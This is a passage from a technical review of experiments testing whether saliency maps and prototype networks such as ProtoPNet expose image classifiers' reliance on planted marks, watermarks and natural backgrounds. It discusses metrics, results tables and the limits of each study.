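The other three methods had higher FAM scores than CCM scores in all three collections, which means that the maps of the spurious and normal networks looked more alike when the tag was present. With a method for detecting shortcuts, the tag should make the maps look less alike, because the two networks differ in how they treat the tag.

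The blur produced clear misses:

| Method (blur) | K-SSD | CCM | FAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.21 / 0.13 / 0.29 | 0.28 / 0.23 / 0.38 | 0.48 / 0.36 / 0.55 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.20 / 0.18 / 0.30 | 0.29 / 0.22 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.38 / 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 / 0.17 / 0.31 | 0.24 / 0.27 / 0.35 | 0.47 / 0.33 / 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.13 / 0.31 / 0.35 | 0.64 / 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.51 / 0.58 / 0.73 |

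No method scored above 0.35 on K-SSD, although the blur was in the picture and the networks demonstrably relied on it. The scores may be low partly because the ideal map highlights only the blurred area. A network could recognise a blurred background by its contrast with the sharp object in front, and a faithful map would then highlight the object's outline. But a user who saw such a map would probably still think that the network was relying on the dog.

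The evidence about clean pictures is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Adebayo and his co-authors conclude that the maps give no warning when the user does not know what to look for. But for the tag, three of the four methods had CCM scores between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity by their own rule, so the spurious network's maps did differ from the normal network's. This difference is hard to interpret because two normal networks with different starting weights might differ just as much, and the results include no such comparison. In any case, users have only one network's maps and nothing to compare them with. User studies, like the one in the same paper, are needed to test whether people can spot the problem.

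Adebayo and colleagues ran the same tests on two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes if the user thought to test for them, and it was less prone to false alarms than the saliency methods, but it had difficulty detecting the blur. The other method ranks training pictures by their influence on a prediction. It ranked marked training pictures at the top, but the user had to choose a marked picture to explain. Similarly, to confirm a suspected shortcut with saliency maps, a developer should map pictures that contain the suspected signal, for the class associated with that signal.

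### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute both the measures and the conclusion. They tested the measures on artificial explanation maps, some perfect and others pure noise, for a simple task with two shapes and a planted stripe. The perfect maps scored 1.000 on K-SSD and the noise scored 0.965. On CCM and FAM the two differed by less than 0.01. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that two random images have a similarity close to zero, so the index evidently depends heavily on how one prepares the maps. This makes the rule of thumb for reading it doubtful, although comparisons between networks within the same table, such as the one for the dogs above, are less affected.

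An alternative, the Explainer Divergence Score, measures how accurately a classifier can identify from an explanation whether the network it came from relied on a planted signal. For each signal, the researchers trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to label each explanation "spurious" or "normal". The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

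The score has a basis in information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P_{\text{spu}}, P_{\text{norm}}),$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions of explanations are. It is 0 if spurious and normal networks produce the same explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. In practice the classifiers were not good enough for the formula to hold, which is why Cardozo and his co-authors report accuracy instead.

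The experiments used two collections of computer-generated images, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (solid objects in coloured rooms). The planted confounder was a small square, a stripe, or noise covering the whole image. The saliency method was Integrated Gradients.

| Collection and signal | Score, all pictures | Score, clean pictures of unrelated classes |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.59 |
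| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The last column covers pictures that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class it went with. Even for these, the classifier detected almost perfectly on 3dshapes whether the network behind the map had learned the shortcut, though the maps showed nothing obvious that a person could have used. The two other kinds of explanation, influential training pictures and extracted concepts, also scored above 0.5 throughout. Influential pictures did better than maps on dSprites (0.80 to 0.89) and worse on 3dshapes (0.68 to 0.87).

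The maps therefore contain some information about the shortcut, even on clean pictures. But the classifier learned from 140 networks with known labels, half of which relied on the signal it was looking for, and no auditor has that advantage. It may also have picked up some general difference between networks trained on marked and unmarked pictures that would not carry over to another signal. The score is best read as an estimate of how much information the maps contain, whether or not anyone could extract it without already knowing the shortcut. On that reading, Cardozo and colleagues mostly agree with Adebayo and colleagues about how well people can use the maps, but disagree with them about how much information the maps contain.

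### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues designed their experiment to test the horse story directly. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a translucent watermark, a pale logo with text near the top of the picture. In the balanced version, half the pictures of each animal carried it, so the watermark was unrelated to the animal. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version, using five data splits and five sets of starting weights.

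The table gives the networks' performance as AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher score for "dog" than a randomly chosen cat.

| Training pictures | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks used the watermark, since their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once it stopped predicting the animal. The balanced networks did equally well in every test condition.

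Clark and his co-authors then made two copies of each test picture, with and without the watermark, and computed maps with five methods: Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a relative of Integrated Gradients based on Shapley values) and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, called LRP-$\epsilon$ and LRP-$\alpha\beta$. Their measure is the relative importance of the watermarked area,

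$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{mean importance of a pixel in the watermark}}{\text{mean importance of a pixel in the whole picture}},$$

where importance is the absolute value of the credit that a pixel receives.

The expected results depend on what causes the highlighting. If the maps highlight what helps to predict the class, the watermark area should matter most in the confounded networks. If they highlight suppressors, the area should matter almost as much in the balanced networks. If they highlight anything unfamiliar, it should stand out only in the networks trained without watermarks. If they highlight whatever is conspicuous, it should be highlighted to a similar degree in all the networks. The first three columns of figures below give the average RIW for cat photographs with the watermark. The last two show how much of the variation in RIW, across pictures with and without the watermark,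 is due to the watermark's presence and how much to the training pictures.

| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermarks | Due to presence (all networks) | Due to training (confounded against balanced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-$\epsilon$ | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 67% | 3% |
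| LRP-$\alpha\beta$ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 54% | 3% |

Without the watermark, the same area had an RIW of roughly 1 in all the networks. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, gave the watermark an RIW of 1.79 on the same cat pictures. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly follow what is conspicuous in the picture. An auditor who used RIW to find networks with a shortcut would pick the wrong ones, because the highest values came from networks that had never seen a watermark. The authors accept that unfamiliarity plays some part. When all three kinds of network are included, the training pictures account for 8–31% of the variation, mostly because of those high values.

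The figure of 2–3% understates how informative the maps are, because the analysis pools pictures with and without the watermark, and the difference between those two groups is much larger than any other effect. The published averages and standard errors allow a rough calculation for watermarked cats alone. If two equally large groups differ by $\Delta$ on average and vary by $\sigma$ within each group, the difference accounts for a share $\Delta^2/(\Delta^2 + 4\sigma^2)$ of the variation. For Integrated Gradients, $\Delta$ is 0.17 and $\sigma$ is about 0.24, which gives 11%. For LRP-$\alpha\beta$ the share is about 19%. So the maps did carry some trace of what the confounded networks had learned, but it would be of little use to an auditor with a single network, who cannot tell whether an RIW of 1.9 is high for that kind of picture. These shares are also somewhat too high, because the published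 figures average each picture's score over five networks.

The confounded networks relied only moderately on the watermark. A watermark that appears on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats shifts the log-odds by $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, less than half the weight of the background in the worked example in the previous section. Many of these networks might not have passed the 85% threshold that Adebayo and colleagues set for a spurious network. If the watermark had only a small effect on the predictions, a faithful map should change only a little. A second experiment partly answers this objection. Clark and colleagues darkened half the animal pictures and lightened half the vehicle pictures in a collection of 30,000. The networks' AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class. For four of the five methods, the share of importance given to lightness still depended mainly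 on how light the test picture was. The exception was deconvolution, which gave more importance to lightness in altered pictures only if the network had learned to use it.

Taking absolute values may have removed useful information. In a confounded network, the watermark should consistently count as evidence for "dog", while in a balanced network it may count for or against "dog", so that its effects partly cancel. Only a signed map, which separates evidence for a class from evidence against it, could show this difference. The horse study used signed maps.

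The results also depend on the saliency method. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that larger values meant darker pixels. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed just as well, but Gradient SHAP and LRP-$\epsilon$ now gave the watermarked area less importance than it had without the watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. It scales each pixel's credit by the pixel's distance from a baseline, here all zeros, so a pale watermark gets a lot of credit when pale pixels are coded as 1 but very little when they are coded as 0. Deconvolution and LRP-$\alpha\beta$ still highlighted the watermark. Some of the false alarms therefore come from the arithmetic of particular methods, and the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which the experiment did not include, may behave differently.

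The watermark was also translucent, so it could act as a suppressor, which makes it hard to say how much importance a correct map should give the area. All the networks were small, with three convolutional layers, and started from random weights. The network in the horse study was pretrained on ImageNet, and its map did not highlight the tag. That could be because pretrained features are less sensitive to such marks, but one network is not enough to tell.

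Neither this experiment nor Adebayo and colleagues' supports inferring a shortcut from a highlighted mark. The two teams used different pictures, marks and networks, and the only saliency method they shared was Integrated Gradients, but both found that maps highlight marks the network does not rely on. In the horse study, the researchers avoided this error by removing the tag and looking at the prediction.

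### When the confounder is missing from the picture

All these methods assign importance to parts of the input image, so they have difficulty explaining errors caused by something missing from it. For example, in the sheep experiment by Bacha and George, described in the first section, no improvement to Grad-CAM could have made it highlight the red square, because the square appeared only in the training images.

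Their alternative, training feature attribution, looks for the evidence there. It first scores each training picture $z$ by how closely it pulls the network's weights $\theta$ in the same direction as the test picture $z'$:

$$S(z, z') = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z),\, \nabla_\theta L(z')\big),$$

where $L$ is the network's error on a picture with its correct label. If the score is positive, a little more training on $z$ would also reduce the error on $z'$. The method then computes the gradient of this score with respect to the pixels of $z$, which gives a saliency map of the training picture. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with red squares, and the maps highlighted the squares.

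In a second experiment, Bacha and George trained small networks on CIFAR-10 images of dogs, ships and cars, and varied the share of dogs with a coloured patch from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the networks soon began to label patched ships as dogs, but they continued to recognise dogs without the patch until nearly all the training dogs had it. A developer who tests only on images without the patch could therefore see good accuracy and sensible maps from a network that a single patch can fool. When the networks mislabelled patched ships, training feature attribution placed a growing share of its most highlighted pixels on the patch as the patch became more common.

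They also checked that the highlighted pixels matter for learning. For 1,000 pairs of training and test pictures, they blanked out most of the training picture, trained the network on it for one more step, and measured the change in the network's error on the test picture. Keeping the 20% of pixels that the method ranked highest reduced the error by 0.08 on average, while keeping a random 20% increased it by 0.08.

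This is better support for the method than the sheep picture, which is a single example. However, the experiments did not test for false alarms as Clark and colleagues did, so nobody knows whether these maps would also highlight a conspicuous square that appeared equally often on sheep and cows. Running Grad-CAM on the training pictures would be a simpler way to look for the square, but nobody knows whether it would avoid such false alarms either.

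### From planted marks to natural backgrounds

Planted marks are easy to study because a researcher can add or remove them without changing anything else. The same was true of the source tag on the horse pictures, which is why cutting and pasting it was enough to show that the model relied on it. Most natural confounders are harder to isolate. Someone who removes the water from behind a duck must put something in its place, and the replacement may also affect the prediction. The duck's outline is also the edge of the water, so when a map highlights that outline, it is unclear whether to attribute the highlight to the duck or the water. Without an agreed ideal map, researchers cannot calculate K-SSD or FAM-GT.

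Experiments with planted confounders also tend to compare extremes. Adebayo and colleagues excluded every network with a spurious score between 10% and 85%. A network trained on natural photographs may well fall in that range, using the background only when the bird is hard to see. Because researchers decide how often the planted mark appears, their results don't measure how often real datasets contain a shortcut that networks learn.

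Most planted marks are sharp and bright, while natural backgrounds such as sky, water and snow are often smooth. If Clark and colleagues are right that maps follow edges and brightness, false alarms are probably more common for logos and tags than for backgrounds, and misses may be more common for backgrounds than for tags. The results for the blur, which removes edges, fit this prediction. Brightness could distort the maps further. With the usual colour scale, a method like Integrated Gradients would tend to assign too much importance to snow and too little to a dark lake, whichever the network had learned to use.

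## Experiments on prototype networks

The saliency maps in the previous section all came from methods that researchers applied to a network after training it. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet as an alternative whose explanations, unlike saliency maps, are "actually used during classification". Experiments support only part of this claim. When every training image of a class contains a planted mark, ProtoPNet turns the mark into a prototype, where a user can see it. But the box that ProtoPNet draws on an image to show where a prototype matched is often a poor guide to the pixels that produced the match.

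### How ProtoPNet classifies a photograph

From a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, ProtoPNet's pretrained backbone and two small extra layers produce a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector $z$ of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, which nominally describes a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. A prototype $p$ is a vector of the same length. The network computes the squared distance $d^2 = \|z - p\|^2$ between the prototype and each cell and converts it into an activation:

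$$a = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ keeps the activation finite when the match is perfect. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a perfect match has an activation of 9.21, a squared distance of 0.1 gives 2.40, and one of 2 gives 0.41. (These distances are invented, as are those in the worked example below.) The network keeps only the highest of the 49 activations, a step called max-pooling, so the match's position in the picture makes no difference.

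The score for each class is a weighted sum of these maxima, and the network converts the scores into probabilities. Chen and colleagues gave each of 200 bird species ten prototypes. In the first stage of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker matched a prototype of that species' head with an activation of 6.5 and a prototype of its wing with an activation of 4.4.

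Training minimises the usual classification error plus two further losses:

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{p \in P_{y_i}} \min_{z} \|z - p\|^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{p \notin P_{y_i}} \min_{z} \|z - p\|^2$$

Here $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for the class of picture $i$, and $z$ runs over the picture's 49 cells. The clustering loss is low if every picture has at least one cell close to a prototype of its own class. The separation loss is low if no cell is close to a prototype of another class.

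In a step called projection, the network then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from any training picture of the same class. Finally, the last layer trains alone, with a penalty that pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning like "this is a duck because it isn't a sparrow".

To display a match, ProtoPNet enlarges the prototype's grid of 49 activations to the size of the photograph by interpolation and draws the smallest box that contains the highest 5% of values. It does this for both the new photograph and the training photograph the prototype came from, and shows the two boxes side by side.

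### Why a planted square becomes a prototype

Suppose every training photograph of one species contains the same green square. The square and the bill are both candidates for a prototype of that species. The square looks the same in every picture, so the cells that contain it have similar vectors. The bill's appearance varies with the bird's pose and the light, and related species have similar bills. The distances below are invented to illustrate this.

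| Prototype | Typical $d^2$, own class | Activation | Typical $d^2$, other classes | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.1 | 2.40 | 2.0 | 0.41 |
| Bill | 0.6 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.69 |

The square does better on both losses. In their experiments, Bontempelli and colleagues multiplied the clustering loss by 0.5 and the separation loss by 0.08. With those weights, and considering each prototype alone, the square contributes $0.5 \times 0.1 - 0.08 \times 2 = -0.11$ and the bill contributes $0.5 \times 0.6 - 0.08 \times 1 = 0.22$. Training lowers the total, so it favours the square. Moving the square around the picture does not change this, because max-pooling detects it in any cell.

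The square also leaves little training signal for learning the bird's features. Suppose there are five classes with two prototypes each, and both prototypes of the marked species show the square. On a marked picture, these two have activations of 2.40 and the other eight have 0.41. The marked species then scores $2 \times 2.40 - 0.5 \times 8 \times 0.41 = 3.16$ and each of the others scores −2.81, which gives the correct species a probability of 99%. As in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, examples already classified this confidently contribute almost nothing to further training. The clustering loss doesn't encourage learning the bird's features either, because it counts only the nearest prototype of the correct class. But if a test picture lacks the square and all ten activations are 0.41, the five classes tie at 20% each.

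The same reasoning suggests that a patch of sea that appears behind only one species is more likely to become a prototype than a patch of sky that appears behind every species, because the separation loss rewards the first and penalises the second. Chen and colleagues' pruning step has a similar limitation. They found that a prototype usually shows background if the training patches closest to it come from several classes, so they remove such prototypes automatically. This removes uninformative backgrounds but keeps confounders such as a planted square, because the patches closest to it all come from one class.

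### Squares on bird photographs

Bontempelli and colleagues tested this on the first five species in CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They placed a coloured square of fixed size at a random position in the training pictures of the black-footed albatross, the Laysan albatross and the crested auklet, using a different colour for each species. The pictures of the other two species, the sooty albatross and the groove-billed ani, had no squares. Each species has only 30 training photographs, but rotated, skewed and sheared copies brought the training set to 4,500 pictures. None of the 132 test pictures has a square.

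In this dataset, confounded CUB, the square perfectly predicts the three marked species during training but doesn't help during testing. It is a much stronger confounder than Clark and colleagues' watermark.

After 15 passes over the training images, ProtoPNet classified them almost perfectly, but on the test images it did far worse than the same network trained without squares. Bontempelli and colleagues plot this gap as a curve averaged over 15 runs but don't give the scores as numbers. They report that ProtoPNet learned the confounders whenever they were present.

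The prototypes fit the calculation above. In one example, both prototypes of a marked species had learned the square, which can happen because ProtoPNet's losses don't require the prototypes of a class to differ. The researchers then added a loss that pushed them apart. One prototype still showed the square, and the other activated on something that was neither interpretable nor useful for classification. Without the square prototype, such a network would be unable to recognise the species. It would have to relearn the species, and it could learn the square again unless something prevented it.

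The experiment bears on fine-tuning because Bontempelli and colleagues froze the backbone, a VGG-16 network. The squares became prototypes without any change to the backbone's features, although the two small layers after the backbone may have adapted. Like a linear probe, prototypes that learn from confounded labels can pick up a shortcut from frozen features. The labels have less influence when whole-image prototypes are selected by their similarity in frozen features.

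Second, they switched off the projection step because it drew the prototypes towards the confounders and made ProtoPNet perform even worse. This is probably because the squares provide many nearly identical vectors. A prototype close to them barely moves when the network replaces it with the vector of a real square, whereas a prototype for a variable feature like the bill may have to move further and become less useful. If so, the step that makes prototypes easy to display also makes the network more dependent on the confounder. Leaving out projection also means that the published comparison understates how badly the standard ProtoPNet would do on confounded CUB.

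### Branches, sky and the edges of X-rays

Bontempelli and colleagues also looked for confounders that nobody had planted. They cut the birds out of the CUB test photographs and pasted them onto the backgrounds of other species. They trained one ProtoPNet on complete photographs and another on birds without backgrounds, and compared their performance on the altered photographs. They took the 20 species with the largest difference and, from these, selected the five with the largest difference in a second round.

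The table shows the results for these five on the test photographs, before any correction. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a species' pictures that the network identifies correctly with the share of its answers for that species that are right. The last two columns show how much of each prototype's strongest activation falls on the bird.

| Species | F1 | On the bird, first prototype | On the bird, second prototype |
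|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 75% | 75% |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 73% | 48% |
| Green violetear (a hummingbird) | 0.67 | 27% | 93% |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 79% | 79% |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 85% | 86% |

The average F1 is 0.56. The shares on the bird average 72%, although the paper reports 68%. The prototypes included branches for the flycatcher and the cliff swallow, and sky for the hummingbird. Ten laypeople inspected the 97 patches that the prototypes highlighted in the training pictures, and at least eight agreed that 19 showed only background.

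These were the worst cases among 200 species, so they are weak evidence of how often ProtoPNet learns a background. But there is good evidence that the network relied on the background for these species, because the researchers measured this by changing the backgrounds rather than by looking at the explanations. The evidence about individual prototypes is weaker. The cliff swallow's prototypes included branches, but on average 85% of their activation fell on the bird. A prototype can apparently show branches in its best matches and respond mainly to birds in other pictures, so a user who judged it by a few examples could be wrong about what it does. Both the patches and the percentages come from ProtoPNet's stretched activation maps, which may be inaccurate.

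In the third dataset, the task was to separate 250 chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from 7,390 of people without any disease. The two groups came largely from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the diagnosis. The test X-rays, 597 positive and 1,147 negative, came from two other collections. ProtoPNet's prototypes covered areas such as the space outside the body, and its F1 score on the test X-rays was 0.26.

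An F1 of 0.26 is very poor. Bontempelli and colleagues averaged F1 over the classes for confounded CUB. If they did the same here, a program that labelled every X-ray positive would also score 0.26, and one that labelled every X-ray negative would score 0.40. The uncorrected network made similar errors to the first program, labelling far too many test X-rays as positive.

In both the bird and X-ray experiments, the prototypes at least showed users something they could object to. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023) reports a similar advantage for PIP-Net, a later prototype network that learns its prototypes before it is trained on any labels. When its developers applied it to fractures and skin cancer, the prototypes made unwanted text in the X-rays easy to spot. However, text and coloured squares are easier to recognise as confounders than a patch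 of sea. The problem persists in newer work. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) included PIP-Net among the networks they retrained to rely less on known spurious correlations.

### What lies behind the box

Bontempelli and colleagues build on the observation that a confounder can affect ProtoPNet's output only if the prototypes respond to it. This is true because every prediction passes through the prototypes, but a user may still not see the confounder among them. For example, the water could raise the activation of a prototype whose box lies on a duck's bill.

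This can happen because a cell of the grid depends on more than the 32-by-32 patch at its position. Each convolutional layer combines neighbouring values from the layer below, so with every layer, more of the photograph can influence a cell. The pixels that can influence a cell are its receptive field. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that in most backbones used for prototype networks, the receptive field covers the whole photograph on average. Among the backbones that Chen and colleagues tested, VGG19 has the smallest average, about 70%. ProtoPNet nevertheless draws its box around the top 5% of the stretched map, so the box can leave out pixels that influenced the cell.

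Carmichael and colleagues also object to stretching the grid over the photograph. This assumes that a cell in the upper left of the grid describes the upper left of the photograph, but nothing in the prediction guarantees this. Suppose a network swapped the rows and columns of its grid just before comparing the cells with the prototypes. Every prediction would stay the same because max-pooling ignores position, but a box in the upper right would move to the lower left. No one trains networks that do this, and convolution tends to preserve position, but the example shows that placing the box requires an assumption about the backbone that is not part of calculating the label.

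Experiments are therefore needed to measure how wrong the box is in practice. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) compared the standard maps of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two alternatives. ProtoTree is a related network that uses its prototypes as the questions in a decision tree. The first alternative, prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), starts with the activation of the best-matching cell and passes it back through the backbone to the pixels, using a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. The second is SmoothGrad multiplied by the pixel values.

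They first tested how well each map identified the pixels that mattered to the match. They masked the pixels each map ranked highest, up to 2% of the photograph, and measured how much of the prototype's similarity remained. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better. For ProtoTree's prototypes on CUB, the standard map scored 196, SmoothGrad 181 and PRP 153. If both axes were in percentages, the worst possible score is 200, so masking the standard map's top pixels hardly affected the match. The standard map also scored worst in every other comparison, including those on car photographs. For ProtoPNet on birds the margins were small, with scores, in the same order, of 78, 74 and 62 for one backbone and 82, 74 and 77 for another.

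In the second test, they counted how often a map seemed to show only background. They took the top 2% of pixels in each map and classed the map as irrelevant if less than 5% of those pixels lay on the bird. Each table cell gives the share of irrelevant maps, first for the prototypes and then for the matching patches in test pictures.

| Network and backbone | Standard map | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
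| ProtoTree, ResNet50 | 35.4% / 51.9% | 8.7% / 14.5% | 0.5% / 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50 | 2.0% / 8.8% | 1.0% / 6.1% | 1.3% / 8.0% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | 15.4% / 23.3% | 11.4% / 19.9% | about 10% / 16.6% |

More than a third of ProtoTree's prototypes and half of its matches on test pictures were background according to its standard maps, but only one prototype was according to PRP. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that inaccurate maps create "a false sense of bias", which this report calls a false alarm. The effect was small for ProtoPNet, probably because its pictures were cropped to the bird, so even a badly placed box is likely to touch the bird.

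The size of the effect for ProtoTree is less certain than the table suggests. PRP is one of the family of methods that highlighted conspicuous watermarks in Clark and colleagues' experiment, whether or not the network relied on them. A sharp bird against a blurred background is also conspicuous, so PRP may place relevance on the bird even when the background contributed. With SmoothGrad, 8.7% of the prototypes and 14.5% of the matches were still classed as irrelevant. PRP did better in the masking test, which is a reason to prefer its figures, but the true share is unknown because nobody planted a confounder in these pictures. By either method, the standard map greatly exaggerated ProtoTree's use of the background.

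The inaccuracy can also make users miss a shortcut. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite *This looks more like that* (Gautam and colleagues, 2022), which introduced PRP and showed that ProtoPNet's standard maps can hide a shortcut based on an artefact such as a watermark. A user who trusted the box would then see part of the object and approve a prototype that responded to the artefact.

Judging by the VGG19 results, some of these prototypes probably do show background. All three methods found many more background prototypes with VGG19 than with ResNet50, although both networks trained on the same cropped birds. The VGG19 was pretrained on ImageNet and the ResNet50 on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. Features that already distinguish species may help a prototype match the bird, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture.

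### Changing the picture outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested the boxes more directly. For each CUB test picture, they found the prototype with the highest activation and drew a box around the top 10% of its activation map. They then used 40 gradient steps to lower the activation as much as possible, making small changes only to pixels outside the box. If the box contained everything that mattered to the match, these changes could not affect the activation.

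The experiments covered four networks. ProtoPool shares its prototypes among classes and uses a similarity function intended to favour localised matches. TesNet measures similarity by projecting a cell's vector onto the prototype instead of using the distance between them. The shift in the box is the area covered by only one of the old and new boxes, as a share of the total area they cover.

| Network | Fall in activation | Shift in the box | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
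|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

Changing pixels outside the explanation could reduce the activation of a ProtoPNet prototype by almost a quarter. In the invented example above, the activation would fall from 2.40 to 1.83, which corresponds to the squared distance nearly doubling from 0.10 to 0.19. After the change, an average of 13.5 prototypes from other classes had overtaken the original one, more than a whole class has. On photographs of cars, the activation fell by 28.4%. With VGG16, which has a smaller receptive field than the ResNet34 backbone in the table, it fell by only 7.0%.

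ProtoTree's accuracy dropped by 12 points, the most of the four networks, even though its activation fell by only 6.5%. This is probably because a small change at one question in the tree can shift a picture towards a different branch.

The test is deliberately a worst case. Small changes chosen using the gradient can fool most image networks, and ordinary photographs do not contain such changes. The results show that pixels outside the box can affect the match, but they do not show that the water behind a duck usually does. In Xu-Darme and colleagues' masking experiment, hiding less than 2% of the photograph removed most of the similarity for ProtoPNet with ResNet50. With VGG19, and for ProtoTree, it took about 7%. So although the receptive field may cover the whole photograph, a match usually depends mainly on a small part of it. The standard map does not always mark that part, and the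 rest of the photograph still has some influence.

Even a correctly placed box may mislead a user about why two patches match. *This looks like that... does it?* (Hoffmann et al., 2021) found that patches can be close in the network's features without looking alike to a person, and that changes as slight as JPEG compression can disturb the matches. Compression can therefore be a confounder, because images from different sources are often compressed differently. If all the photographs of one species came from the same website, a prototype could respond to traces of that site's compression while its box showed a wing, which a user would accept as a reasonable explanation.

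Vision transformers probably make the boxes even less reliable. These networks divide a picture into patches, but in every layer each patch's vector can take in information from all the others. Xue and colleagues (2022), who designed the prototype network ProtoPFormer for vision transformers, reported that prototypes added to a vision transformer in the ordinary way strongly tend to activate on the background. The network may be relying on the background, but a vector at a background position may also contain information about the bird. Carmichael and colleagues add that ProtoPFormer and another transformer-based design, ViT-NeT, omit the projection step, so their prototypes do not correspond to any particular training patch.

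### How much of the explanation is faithful by design

The claim that ProtoPNet is faithful by design holds for the last part of its calculation. Anyone with the activations and weights can reproduce the network's exact scores by computing a weighted sum. A prototype with a weight of zero has no effect on the prediction.

The guarantee does not extend to the backbone, which converts pixels into vectors and is as opaque in ProtoPNet as in any other deep network. The box is a crude attempt to explain the backbone's part after the fact, since it uses none of the backbone's weights. Rudin's objection to explanations of black boxes therefore applies to the box too, although she helped develop ProtoPNet. Xu-Darme and colleagues go further and argue that prototype networks with deep backbones are not really explainable by design, because a small distance between two vectors need not correspond to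 anything a person can understand. That seems right for subtle cues such as compression, but it is too harsh for the planted squares, which the prototypes displayed clearly.

Some repairs, such as PRP, keep the network and replace the map. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf et al., 2023) does this by computing Shapley values for each prototype's similarity score, which divide the score among the pixels according to their effect on it. These maps take the backbone into account, but they are saliency maps and bring back difficulties that prototype networks were supposed to avoid, such as giving credit to suppressors.

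Sacha and colleagues tried two other repairs, which change the network so that the standard map becomes more accurate. The simpler one covers random rectangles in half of the training pictures with grey or noise. The other adds a loss that penalises any difference between a prototype's activation map for the full picture and its map for a copy showing only the highlighted region. The table shows the results for ProtoPNet.

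| Training | Fall in activation | Shift in the box | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| Random rectangles | 5.0% | 16.7% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Rectangles and alignment loss | 1.7% | 8.5% | 76.5% | 74.0% |

Hiding rectangles produced most of the improvement in activation and slightly raised accuracy, with almost no extra training time. The alignment loss made the boxes more stable but lengthened training by about 40%. For ProtoPool, neither method moved the box much.

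Carmichael and colleagues chose a stricter solution, a network called PixPNet whose backbone has a limited receptive field. Each cell can depend only on a known part of the photograph, and the display shows exactly that part. Water outside the displayed region therefore cannot have contributed to the match, which relevance propagation cannot guarantee for an ordinary backbone. Within the region, the display still does not show how much the bill and the water next to it each contributed. They report accuracy competitive with that of other prototype networks.

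Even with these changes, training still rewards a network for learning a confounder. A coloured square fits easily into a small receptive field, where it satisfies the clustering and separation losses just as easily. On confounded CUB, a network with perfectly accurate boxes could still learn the squares and fail on the test pictures, although its user would have a better chance of finding out why.

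## Backgrounds and co-occurring objects in real image collections

Natural backgrounds are harder to isolate than planted marks, so some researchers build composite pictures with backgrounds they choose, and others mark the object's location in existing photographs. Composites make it easier to measure how much a network relies on the background, but only existing photographs show which correlations occur naturally.

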